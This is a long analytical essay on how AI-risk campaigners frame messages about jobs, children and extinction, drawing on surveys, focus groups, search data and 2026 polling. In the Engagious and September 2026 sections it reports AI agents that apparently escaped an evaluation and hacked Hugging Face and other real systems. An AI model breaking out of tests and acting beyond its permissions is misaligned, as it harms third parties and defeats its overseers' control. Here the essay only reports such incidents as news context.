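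The test did not measure attention. Respondents had agreed to take a survey that showed them all four messages. On a phone, they could have scrolled past any of them. Trippenbach and colleagues believe that people notice a warning of extinction and then dismiss it. If so, a forced choice between four messages would record only the dismissal.

The strongest evidence against leading with jobs comes from the study's focus groups. People cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected the danger to political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone might therefore find the jobs message the most compelling of the four and respond by retraining, which is sensible but doesn't help a campaign for new laws. Parents can't protect their children by retraining, so the messages about children may produce more demand for regulation, even though they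 ranked second.

A campaigner could try to solve this problem by changing the message about jobs. He could tell an accountant that companies are making decisions about millions of jobs without asking anyone, and that her senator can vote on a bill about it, instead of telling her that AI may replace her. The focus groups suggest this might work, since some participants already saw AI as another way for the rich to make money at other people's expense. The new message would still have to be tested against one about extinction that also mentions a bill her senator can vote on.

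Lack of familiarity could also explain extinction's low rank. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, argues that most laypeople and policymakers have never heard of extinction risk, and that AI policy organisations are wrong to treat persuasion as the main difficulty. He devised a campaign for ControlAI, a group that warns about superintelligence, so he has an interest in this view. But his view fits the format of the test. The therapist message is fourteen words long, and the others were about the same length. That is enough space to warn about redundancy, which every adult understands, but not to explain why a computer program would want to kill anyone or how it could.

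People who have time to hear the explanation may respond differently. After the hour-long event at Harvard, Kestin and Soares found that 96% of the matched respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. Because 93% had agreed beforehand, this is weak evidence about the general public. It does show that extinction, which ranked last in the test of fourteen-word messages, can hold the attention of an interested audience. The two findings don't conflict, and campaigners may need different messages for posters and lectures.

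The sponsors had a view before they ran the test. In July 2025 the Seismic Foundation's founder, Sander Volten, said people cared about AI because they had begun to understand how it would affect their children, relationships, jobs and mental health. But Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them all to action, and they want policies that reduce catastrophic risks. Their work would have been easier if extinction warnings had ranked first, so Volten's statement doesn't mean that the foundation wanted those warnings to rank low.

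Their expectations could still have affected the wording. People who believe a theme is too abstract may write abstract messages about it without meaning to. The simplest safeguard would be to have people who believe in each theme write its messages. For instance, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute could write the three about extinction, and a trade union could write the three about jobs.

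### Jobs and relationships in five countries

The message test followed the Seismic Foundation's much larger June 2025 survey, which covered about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI low among the problems they considered important, but they expected it to make many of the others worse.

Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey of 10,000 people, found more concern that AI would replace human relationships (60%) than that it would lead to mass unemployment (57%). With a sample that large, the gap is probably not due to chance, but it is too small to matter much to a campaigner. Just over two thirds of parents said they would worry if their child had a romantic relationship with an AI, and 52% would worry about a friendship. Half of Americans and 37% of French people thought it would be infidelity for a partner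 to become deeply attached to an AI.

These results suggest that the everyday danger that worries people most could be harm to relationships rather than job loss. They also match the answers to Pew's open question, in which Americans who saw AI as a high risk mentioned the erosion of human abilities and relationships three times as often as job loss. In the message test, jobs ranked above children, but children are a narrower theme than relationships, and the test covered only the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues think that inflation and the cost of living made American respondents more sensitive to threats to their income.

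Worries about work went beyond unemployment. Among students, 60% were concerned that they would struggle to find a job. In focus groups, people with jobs often talked about respect and how easily they could be replaced, at a time when American unemployment was low. A forecast of the unemployment rate would not cover all of these concerns, because a person may keep her job and still resent becoming the assistant to a program that does the interesting half of it.

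To find the people most likely to act, the Seismic Foundation asked every respondent to place themselves between fifteen pairs of opposing statements. The researchers combined answers that tended to go together into a smaller set of scales, then used a statistical model to sort people into twenty groups with similar positions on those scales. They selected five groups that were worried about some aspect of AI and inclined to take part in politics. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend two of these groups most strongly.

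The first group, called Tech-Positive Urbanites, would number about 20 million people across the five countries. Its members use AI eagerly, often have technical office jobs and protest more than average. They are twice as likely as other people to say that AI could soon do almost all of their job. A campaign about jobs would suit them.

The World Guardians, who would number about 31 million, are harder to reconcile with Trippenbach and colleagues' argument. They vote, sign petitions and are the most likely of all the groups to say that AI has too little regulation (60%). But they don't feel their own jobs are particularly at risk. They worry about future generations, climate change and the use of AI to make decisions in war. They sound like an audience for a warning about humanity's future, and the researchers say the group considers existential risks alongside other dangers to society.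 If the people who are easiest to mobilise care about dangers beyond their own lives, a message that ranks last with the general public can still be the right one for them. The researchers don't report how this group would have ranked the eighteen messages.

AI has become more salient since the survey. In *AI becomes a top global concern*, Zhang and Johnson describe a poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British research firm Public First. Just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. The five-year time frame probably raised AI's ranking, because many people see AI as a future problem. In a poll of American voters reported in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues, though ahead of guns, climate change and abortion.

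Concern about jobs may be stronger outside the original five countries. In June 2026 the Swedish think tank Futurion (2026) published a follow-up with the Seismic Foundation. Swedes were most pessimistic about AI's effects on disinformation and unemployment, and a larger share of them expected AI to worsen unemployment than in any of the countries surveyed a year earlier. The difference may be due as much to the additional year of AI news as to differences between countries.

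### What people searched for

Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a phrase, to compare interest in different dangers from August 2021 to September 2025. Searches measure attention more directly than surveys do, because people choose what to search for. Searches for "AI extinction" were low throughout and peaked when the Center for AI Safety released its statement in late May 2023. The British summit that November had little effect on them.

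Searches for "AI suicide" rose much higher. They peaked three times, each time when newspapers reported the death of someone who had talked at length with a chatbot. The reports were about a Belgian man in April 2023; Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, in October 2024; and Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, in August 2025. The last peak was the only one during which many people also searched for "AI regulation". The authors conclude that a story any parent can imagine led people to look up regulation, which two years of warnings about extinction had not done.

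The comparison probably shows that the deaths attracted more searches, but other conclusions from it are less certain. Google Trends sets the highest point on a graph to 100 and scales everything else to match, without giving the number of searches, so a huge peak in one month makes every other month look close to zero. "AI regulation" may have had a steady and respectable number of searches before August 2025 that hardly shows on a graph with that peak. The graph also leaves out other terms that people worried about extinction might type, such as "superintelligence" or "will AI kill us".

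Searches for "AI regulation" rose during only one of the three peaks, although all three stories were about a death. Any parent can imagine a death like Setzer's as easily as one like Raine's, and Setzer's mother also sued the company behind the chatbot, yet his story brought no similar rise. The search data don't explain what was different about August 2025, so campaigners can't count on the next such story having the same effect.

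Trippenbach and colleagues didn't include a search about jobs, so their graphs provide no evidence that job loss attracts more searches than extinction does. The graphs compare extinction with suicide and regulation, and they support using children as a theme. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that search data are volatile and don't necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

Campaigners have taken up the theme of children in any case. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* calls for a ban on AI products that exploit children's emotional attachment, and for companies to test chatbots before release, as drug companies test drugs, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that such rules will later extend to catastrophic risks. A law requiring tests before release would be a start, but legislators would have to add tests for those risks, because a test for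 whether a chatbot encourages self-harm would not show whether the same system could help someone build a weapon. Trippenbach and colleagues admit that a campaign could stall at age limits and parental controls. Focus groups in 2026 examined whether campaigners can lead an audience from jobs or children to catastrophe.

### A test with a control group

The FrameWorks Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to talk about social problems, reported three online survey experiments with 7,867 American adults in *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The researchers randomly assigned people to read one short message for at least 30 seconds, or to read nothing, and then asked everyone the same questions. This method avoids the main weakness of a ranking because it compares each message with no message instead of with other messages, so in principle all of them could succeed or all could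 fail.

The researchers tested 32 messages, with about 225 people in each group. The messages were about bias in AI systems, who controls the technology and how governments should regulate it, and none was mainly about jobs or extinction. FrameWorks published the results in May 2026 but dates the surveys to between July 2022 and March 2023, when ChatGPT was new or did not yet exist. The table gives the results FrameWorks cites to support its recommendations, as percentage changes from the group that read nothing.

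| Message | Belief | Change |
|---|---|---|
| AI is only as good as its data (two versions) | Biased AI causes harm (two measures) | +2.75% to +7.24% |
| | AI is unbiased | −2.99% and −3.23% |
| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.42% and −6.23% |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.75% |
| AI echoes the interests of the powerful | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.50% |
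| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.57% |
| | AI is unbiased | −3.99% |

The changes are small, and not all of them are statistically significant. If the researchers compared every message with the control group on all five sets of questions, they made 160 comparisons, and chance would make about eight look significant at the usual threshold. FrameWorks describes no correction for this. The largest effects are still plausible because they are the ones the messages were written to produce. For example, people who have just read that biased data lead to harmful results should be more likely to agree that biased AI causes harm.

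All the results in the table are about understanding. The surveys also measured support for stricter laws and how much a candidate's position on AI would matter to people's votes, but FrameWorks cites no effect on either to support its recommendations. Similarly, Menon and Zhang's forecasts about job loss raised concern without changing views on policy. It seems easier to teach people something about AI with a short message than to change what they want the government to do.

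One of FrameWorks' recommendations would make extinction harder to explain. FrameWorks treats the idea that AI doesn't need humans as a misconception, and advises communicators to describe the people who choose the data, design the system and interpret its results. This helps if the aim is to hold those people responsible for discrimination. But a campaigner who warns about loss of control needs the audience to believe that a future system could act without anyone's help.

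The same message can also do badly by one method and well by the other. If the MaxDiff test had shown people the message that AI echoes the interests of the powerful alongside three warnings about children, most would probably have found it dry and picked it as the worst of the four. Yet when FrameWorks compared it with no message, agreement that biased generative AI causes harm was 6.5% higher among the people who had read it.

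## Focus groups that moved from present harms to catastrophe

Warnings about job loss are popular, so a campaigner who fears extinction could start with jobs and work up to catastrophe. In July and August 2026 Engagious, an American firm that tests political and commercial messages, tried this on focus groups of conservatives and liberals. Conservatives didn't find the catastrophic part plausible until the firm added a real incident, in which AI agents broke into another company's computers. The tests can't show how much of the change was due to the incident, or whether starting with jobs helped at all. Campaigners also disagree about whether it is honest, or even useful, to win people over with a fear that isn't the speaker's main concern.

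### How a dial test works

In a dial test, focus group members turn a dial up or down as they listen to a speech to show how they feel about it. Software plots the average reading from moment to moment, so researchers can see which sentences made it rise or fall. The method goes back to around 1940, when the sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld and Frank Stanton of CBS gave radio listeners a green button to press when they liked something and a red one to press when they didn't. Engagious moved its dial tests online in 2020, which lets it put people from different parts of the country in the same group. According to Engagious' *We solve messaging challenges*, the firm watches people's reactions and then uses them to find out why a message did or didn't move people.

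MaxDiff and most survey experiments measure reactions to a whole message, but a dial test can identify the weak sentence in it. If a speech averages 60 out of 100 but falls to 35 whenever it mentions a company executive, the speechwriter knows what to cut. The main drawback is that the groups are small. In a group of ten, one person turning the dial from 50 to zero lowers the average by five points. A high score also shows only that people liked a sentence as they heard it. They may not believe it a week later, and they may adjust their views to fit in with the others once the discussion starts.

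Engagious has plenty of experience with political focus groups. According to its *Swing Voter Project*, it holds monthly sessions with NPR, the American public radio network, for people who voted for Joe Biden in 2020 and Donald Trump in 2024.

### From jobs to catastrophe in four steps

Engagious held the first round of AI tests on 28 and 29 July and the second on 13 and 20 August, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a script in four steps:

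1. Current problems: jobs, data centres, harm to children, dehumanisation and loss of privacy.
2. Emerging problems: the story of AI agents that escaped a test and hacked another company.
3. Future problems: people using AI to cause catastrophic harm, people using it to gain control over others, and AI threatening humans by itself.
4. Government rules, which the script says are necessary because the leading companies don't take safety seriously.

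The script proposes six rules. The Department of Energy would test AI systems for risks, and companies would have to report worrying incidents and keep a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The government would tighten export controls on AI chips. States could pass their own safety laws if Congress did nothing, and local people would have more say over data centres.

Engagious expected that a speaker who began with problems people already recognised would earn some credibility, and could then use it in the same speech to introduce catastrophic risks and finally the need for regulation. Trippenbach and colleagues had hoped this approach would work for whole campaigns.

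Only the last of the three future problems resembles the danger that Yudkowsky and Soares write about. A participant could accept the third step while thinking of terrorists or a dictator, so the tests cover catastrophe broadly and provide little evidence about extinction.

### From three executives to one incident

In the first round, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

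A week earlier, OpenAI had announced that its models had gone rogue during an evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to use (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). More details came out during the first round. A reporter for Fortune (2026) described Hugging Face's 23-page account as a "strange, stapled sci-fi novel".

For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with a simple version of this story. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", with participants no longer dismissing the future problems as fearmongering. It concluded that the revised narrative works with men and women of both ideologies.

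The result fits some of the earlier research. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, people already accepted that an existential catastrophe would be terrible, but doubted that it would happen. Tversky and Kahneman had suggested that people judge an unprecedented event by how easily they can imagine a story that leads to it, and the hack supplies a beginning for such a story. A conservative also needs less trust to be moved by the hack than by Amodei's warning, which is a prediction by someone who sells AI. She only has to believe that the hack happened, and OpenAI had little reason to invent something so embarrassing.

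The incident also reminded participants of films and television, including *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Maximum Overdrive*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Engagious thinks the script may have encouraged this, because the new version included an admission that AI risk sounds like science fiction. The association apparently did no serious harm, perhaps because science fiction came up in the script alongside a real event.

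### What the tests can't show

Engagious didn't assign people at random to the July and August rounds, so comparing the two isn't an experiment. The August participants may have been more worried about AI to begin with, for instance because they had seen two or three more weeks of news about it. The firm's summary also doesn't give the number of participants or any dial scores, so readers can't tell how large "sizable" is.

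The script changed in other ways too. In July it claimed that AI is making people dumber, which did poorly because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. In August Engagious replaced this with the claim that AI is dehumanising, which scored much better, especially with liberals. According to the firm's theory, a more convincing account of present problems should make listeners more willing to believe in future ones. The improvement may therefore have come partly from the new opening, partly from admitting the resemblance to science fiction, and partly from no longer mentioning three executives whom conservatives didn't find persuasive.

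The tests also don't show that starting with jobs helps, because both rounds started with present problems. The July result is weak evidence against this, since conservatives heard about jobs, children and data centres first and still weren't persuaded about catastrophe. A proper test would randomly assign several hundred people to four versions of the script, which would include the present problems, the incident, both or neither. If the incident worked just as well alone, campaigners could leave out the present problems.

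Engagious also tested a "techno-optimistic" script, and participants didn't believe its promises about health, food and the economy or its description of AI as an "infinitely patient tutor". This evidence is weaker than it seems because the firm calls this script "opposition" and the other "pro-safety", and an AI company's own speechwriters might have made a better case.

The incident may be useful as evidence only for a limited time. The fullest accounts, from OpenAI and two independent firms, appeared on 26 August (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), six days after the last session. Participants therefore heard a simplified story based on early information, and nobody was there to argue that the incident was an ordinary security failure, as somebody would in a real campaign.

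### Rules that people wanted anyway

Perhaps the most useful finding is that in the first round, before Engagious had made any changes, participants supported all six rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe.

Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly. They distrusted bureaucracy, so they preferred specific rules to "more regulation." Some liberals doubted that the rules would work, and one woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?" Some conservative men worried that nothing would stop China if the United States restrained itself, though most of them supported a binding international agreement. They mainly wanted China to follow the same rules as the United States, which is much less than the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose.

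Even if people support the rules without believing in catastrophe, a campaigner might still try to persuade them of it, because they may not care enough about the rules to vote on them. But believing in catastrophe doesn't guarantee that they will. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters taken shortly before the incident. In that poll, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of voters considered extinction likely and left AI out of their top two, and they made up more than nine in ten of those who expected extinction. Making catastrophe plausible to the remaining voters might add to this group without changing how anyone votes.

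### The case for starting with what people feel

For about a decade, donors worried about existential risk spent hundreds of millions of dollars trying to persuade universities, think tanks and governments. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026 safety advocates were also paying attention to social media videos, and saw an opportunity in the public's growing anger at AI companies.

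Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 protest in San Francisco, where between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched to stop the race to build more powerful AI. An AI-generated picture of the event showed a dense crowd behind a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS", but the real protesters carried signs such as "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER", a reference to the processors that run AI.

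Alex McCoy, who works on left-wing coalitions for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that conversations about extinction won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but that jobs, surveillance, children and data centres will. He sees these issues as more than pretexts, because he thinks they have the same cause as extinction risk: a few investors and executives have enormous power and answer to nobody. John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, was more openly strategic, saying that extinction was his main concern but that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

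Safety advocates sought such an alliance in the campaign for SB 1047, the Californian bill on catastrophic risks, when they asked for support from SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, whose members were worried about AI taking their work. Leicht gives this example in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*. He sees the appeal for both sides, since workers who want AI to slow down and researchers who want more time to make it safe can support the same delay. But he warns that siding with workers threatened by AI makes it harder to talk to officials who want it to advance quickly.

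*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), an essay by a technology entrepreneur, cites a randomised trial from March 2026 by the research group Social Change Lab. In the trial, 3,467 British adults read about AI's harms. On an index of their willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

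The trial is better evidence about action than a ranking of messages is. Its index seems to set the strongest harm at 100 and measure the others against it, so extinction's score of 14 doesn't mean that only 14% of people would act on it. The trial supports starting with the environment more than starting with jobs. The entrepreneur acknowledges that jobs scored surprisingly low, and argues that people act on harms that are specific, local, immediate and possible to fight. A data centre at the end of the road fits this description much better than a forecast of unemployment.

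To show the same difference outside a survey, the essay compares an extinction protest in London that drew about 300 people with a petition against a data centre that collected over 1,800 signatures in a small Pennsylvania town. The numbers aren't comparable, because signing a petition takes far less effort than joining a protest. But the petition did stop the data centre, and few campaigns about extinction have achieved what they asked for.

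A reader replied that extinction risk was "massively overblown" and that they would never join a movement devoted only to it, but would join one about the harms AI is already causing. A broad coalition could gain people like this, but they would probably object if it later demanded a halt to superintelligence.

### Using unemployment to win a ban

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred of the University of Oslo take the idea much further, asking how campaigners could win a lasting international ban on advanced AI research. Other philosophers had proposed using AI accidents as warning shots. Sterri and Skjelbred object that companies can dismiss a small accident as a glitch, that a large one may come too late for anyone to act, and that there may be no warning at all.

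Mass unemployment, they argue, would be harder to explain away. Unions would organise across borders, and small business owners might join them. Once the crisis was undeniable, the public might agree to freeze AI at a level where it couldn't take any more jobs, which would incidentally protect everyone from extinction. This would work only if the losses were rapid. If they were gradual, governments could ease discontent with small concessions, and workers might blame themselves for failing to learn new skills. There were already signs of this in the focus groups of Trippenbach and colleagues, where participants treated retraining as their own responsibility.

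This implies that campaigners should let automation happen quickly, and perhaps oppose policies that soften its effects, such as a basic income. Sterri and Skjelbred write, "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion." They call the strategy ethically dubious and accept that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power or increase the risk of war. They defend it on the grounds that society generally allows companies to replace workers with machines, so allowing automation is less objectionable than allowing accidents.

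The accident in 2026, a hack, came before mass unemployment. Conservatives in the Engagious focus groups were unmoved by a script that began with job loss, but changed their minds after the firm added the hack. A few focus groups can't show whether job loss or accidents would sustain a movement for years, and OpenAI could still treat the incident as a fault it can fix. But Sterri and Skjelbred were probably too quick to give up on warning shots, at least as a way of making the danger believable.

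### Honesty

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, an online supplement to the book he wrote with Yudkowsky, Soares argues that people who fear superintelligence should not hide that fear and talk about jobs, bioterrorism or data centres' water use instead. He thinks listeners notice, because arguments about something the speaker considers secondary tend not to make complete sense, and that they conclude the speaker is confused or hiding something. He also doubts there is time to lead the public from familiar problems to superintelligence over many years.

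The AI researcher Andrew Ng, who disagrees with Soares about extinction, makes a similar complaint. In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, he says he respects the honesty of people who sincerely fear extinction, but is concerned about organisations that survey the public to find whatever messages will turn people against AI.

Engagious is open to this charge. It dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber because the claim tested badly, and would presumably have kept it if people had liked it, whether or not it was true. Political parties and companies test their messages the same way, which is a reason to be wary of them too.

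A speaker who follows the four-step script talks about jobs first and about AI threatening humanity later in the same speech. This hides nothing important from the listener, so it isn't what Soares describes. Any explanation involves choosing which true thing to say first. It becomes a problem when a campaigner talks about jobs for months to people who would feel tricked if they learned why. Sterri and Skjelbred's plan has this problem, because it needs some campaigners to encourage automation while others organise the workers whom automation hurts. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan could undermine itself if the public found out. A union leader who read their paper would have good reason to distrust an AI safety researcher who later offered to help.

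Suspicion could also damage genuine support. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Leicht points to the federal ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected earlier that year. He thinks senators took public opposition to the ban seriously because it looked spontaneous. If well-funded safety groups had organised that opposition, the ban's supporters could have called it manufactured, and might have convinced officials to discount public concern about AI in general.

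### Different fears, different laws

Even an honest campaign about jobs may lead to laws that don't address the risk of extinction. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges AI safety researchers to prioritize the future of work, recommends help for displaced workers, royalties for people whose work trains AI, and better ways to detect AI-generated content. These could all be good policies, but a government could adopt all of them and still leave companies free to build superintelligence.

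Some policies on jobs could even weaken support for limits on AI development. A generous wage insurance scheme funded by a tax on AI companies would give laid-off workers less reason to be angry and give the government a financial interest in the companies' growth. Someone who joined the campaign to protect her income could reasonably leave once the scheme passed.

It isn't clear that job fears would produce good policy on jobs, either. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht finds problems with all the main proposals. A basic income would keep people solvent but give them neither purpose nor bargaining power, and most Americans opposed it in 2020. Shares of computing power would mean little to most voters. Rules that keep humans involved in decisions look like red tape, and bans on using AI for certain tasks would eventually push work to competitors. He suggests combining proposals and supporting industries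 that could absorb displaced workers, but admits he has no complete answer. He expects politicians to turn to old ideas such as tariffs if experts have nothing better to offer.

The Engagious script itself has this mismatch. It opens with jobs, but none of its six rules would save or replace any. Data centres are the only item in the first step with an obvious remedy in the fourth. Participants didn't seem to mind, perhaps because nobody asked them which problem each rule would solve, as a journalist or an opponent would.

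*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by an entrepreneur, replies that the public only has to make the issue impossible to ignore, and experts can then write the laws. Testing before release, incident reporting and independent oversight would help against both ordinary and catastrophic harms. The essay's main example is Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner partly attributed to harmful material online. Her father's campaign contributed to the Online Safety Act, which gave new powers to an existing regulator, Ofcom, and put duties on online platforms that ministers have since extended well beyond the original problem. The essay admits that nobody has shown that a law on AI's everyday harms would grow in the same way to cover the most advanced systems. Such growth seems more likely for incident reporting, which a regulator could gradually make stricter, than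 for a halt to development, because even strict reporting rules would not stop development.

Leicht doubts that a mass movement could stay focused on catastrophe. Useful safety policies change as the technology does, but movements form around simple demands and treat changes to them as betrayal. Members also can't tell whether a new demand is working, because they can't see the risk of extinction fall the way they could see road deaths fall after a seatbelt law. He expects the movement's focus to shift to inequality, the environment and hostility to big companies, and prefers narrow groups that each represent one constituency, such as artists who care about copyright.

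McCoy answers that Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and that organised groups that take part will influence the result. If the safety community stays away, he told Transformer, "its concerns will be left out". He is right that staying away has a drawback, but so does joining a large group that wants something else. McCoy thinks job displacement and AI acting against its overseers have the same cause, so a coalition can fight both at once. A commenter on Transformer's article objected that the second is in no sense an extension of the first, and that solving one would leave the other untouched.

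### On the doorstep

One canvasser's experience suggests that many strangers don't need a gentle introduction to the larger danger, although the dispute assumes they do. *101 Humans of New York on the Risks of AI* reports face-to-face interviews with 101 people in New York and New Jersey, about half of them at their front doors and most of the rest in parks. The canvasser introduced the survey as about "the impact of AI on all of us" and asked directly about superhuman AI. Nearly everyone worried that it could become too powerful for humans to control. Of the 96 people with an opinion on whether companies should develop it, only two wanted them to go ahead under current rules or as fast as possible.

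The questions themselves raised the subject, and the canvasser acknowledges other sources of bias. Hearing the full list of answers often confused people, so for most questions the canvasser waited for a reply and then offered only the two or three options that seemed closest to it. One question asked about politicians who support "limits on developing more powerful AI", and some people who hated AI said they would be less likely to vote for such a politician. They had apparently remembered "more powerful AI" and forgotten "limits". A campaigner who uses an ordered four-step argument can probably expect similar misunderstandings.

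Some of the people who feared AI also opposed treaties and politicians who wanted to limit it, because they trusted neither foreign governments nor their own. One man refused to say whether anyone should develop superhuman AI, comparing the question to whether he wanted the grass to be pink. He said AI already existed and somebody would always build more of it. A better opening about jobs or a more frightening story about Hugging Face would do little to change his mind. He is a good example of what Sherman meant in telling Transformer that the task was less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference".

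## The September 2026 resignation and the surge of concern about extinction

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and its rival OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. His posts on X had more than 100 million views by the next morning, and at the end of the month a Quinnipiac poll found 73% of Americans concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Extinction got attention that September, but it is less clear that the public became more worried. When pollsters repeated earlier questions in the same words, they got nearly the same answers, and those questions weren't about extinction.

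### Seven posts on X

Coxon had spent three years working on pretraining at the two companies, the stage when a language model learns from a huge amount of text. He wrote that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" and that some of the people building AI thought it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) also quotes his prediction of "superhuman systems that can hack anything". Readers had some reason to take this seriously, because both companies had announced over the summer that their models had broken out of tests and into real computer systems.

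*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that there was more to Coxon's argument than the headlines suggested. Coxon said the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure it was under, not that it was fake. He said researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped, and he didn't think private companies should be making that decision alone. The 2023 statement on extinction had given neither a cause nor a remedy. Coxon blamed the race between companies, and his objection to their deciding alone implied that somebody else, presumably governments, should decide how far it goes.

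The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. In the survey by Coleman and colleagues, the median American had given extinction from any cause a 5% chance over the century. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best but admitted that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

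His reply probably helped the story a lot. A company can usually dismiss a former employee as disgruntled or badly informed, but Anthropic could hardly do that after the head of the relevant research had publicly agreed with the one who resigned.

It's hard to say how many people saw the posts. Fortune, in an article written with the Associated Press, reports that they reached more than 100 million people overnight. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, gives 169 million views by 13 September. But X counts a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, whether or not the user reads it, and can count the same person more than once. The number of people who read what Coxon wrote must be much smaller than either figure.

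*Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (Reuters, 2026) reports that 69% of the 1,277 adults in a Reuters/Ipsos survey that ended on 20 September said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development. People tend to exaggerate how closely they follow the news, and the question was about the companies' response, not Coxon himself. Still, the result suggests that the subject had reached well beyond people who use X.

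Other researchers had left AI companies over safety without drawing this much attention. By paddo's count, Coxon's posts had 28 times the views of those by Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Leike had co-led the company's team on controlling superintelligence and was much better known in the field, so Coxon's rank can't explain the difference. The hacks over the summer may explain some of it, since readers in 2024 had no recent example of an AI system escaping. Coxon was also blunter, and colleagues still at the company backed him.

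Within a week, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published a long essay calling on the leading American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed it. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". paddo took this to mean that the two had never disagreed about the facts, only about whether to keep building, which Amodei still intended to do.

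Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. He had started with jobs the previous autumn, as many campaigners recommend, but the reason he gave for a ban was that "the very people building this technology" thought it might threaten humanity.

### What Americans told pollsters

Public First, a British polling firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for *Politico* between 13 and 15 September. It asked them how great the risk was that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% called the risk almost certain, 20% significant and 26% moderate. News reports described the total as about two thirds, although the three figures add up to 63%.

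Some people may have chosen "moderate" as a safe middle answer without having thought about the subject. Without the "moderate" answers, the share falls to 37%. Another 22% thought the risk very small or nonexistent. Landymore's headline that most Americans are "terrified" goes well beyond these answers, since a person can see a moderate risk of something without being terrified of it.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people. They were also concerned about jobs and hopeful about scientific advances, and they preferred slowing AI development to stopping it.

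The highest figure came at the end of the month, when 38% of adults in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 11% were not concerned at all.

The same poll asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans came first, by 52% to 33%. The 73% could therefore include people whose concern about human survival comes from imagining a dictator or a terrorist with a powerful AI system. Coxon and Hubinger were warning mainly about systems that nobody controls. If only a third of the public finds that danger more worrying, many of the people who seem to agree with them are more afraid of what humans will do with AI.

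The fear that terrorists will use AI and the fear that AI will escape human control can lead to the same demands. A law requiring companies to test systems before release could catch both a system that helps terrorists and one that resists its operators. Limiting the most powerful systems to a few trusted operators would address the fear of terrorism, but would do little about a system that escapes those operators' control.

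Answers about what to do varied with the options each poll offered. *Politico*'s poll gave people two options, and 48% wanted to pause because AI was already "good enough", while 31% wanted to continue for its benefits. Quinnipiac gave four, and 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing would probably accept a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slower development would be good and 13% thought it would be bad. None of these answers shows that people would give up much for a slowdown or pause, but few respondents wanted faster development.

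### Survival and jobs side by side

Before 2026, people usually expressed more concern about job loss than about extinction when pollsters named both. By September the gap seems to have closed, although the best evidence comes from separate polls with different questions.

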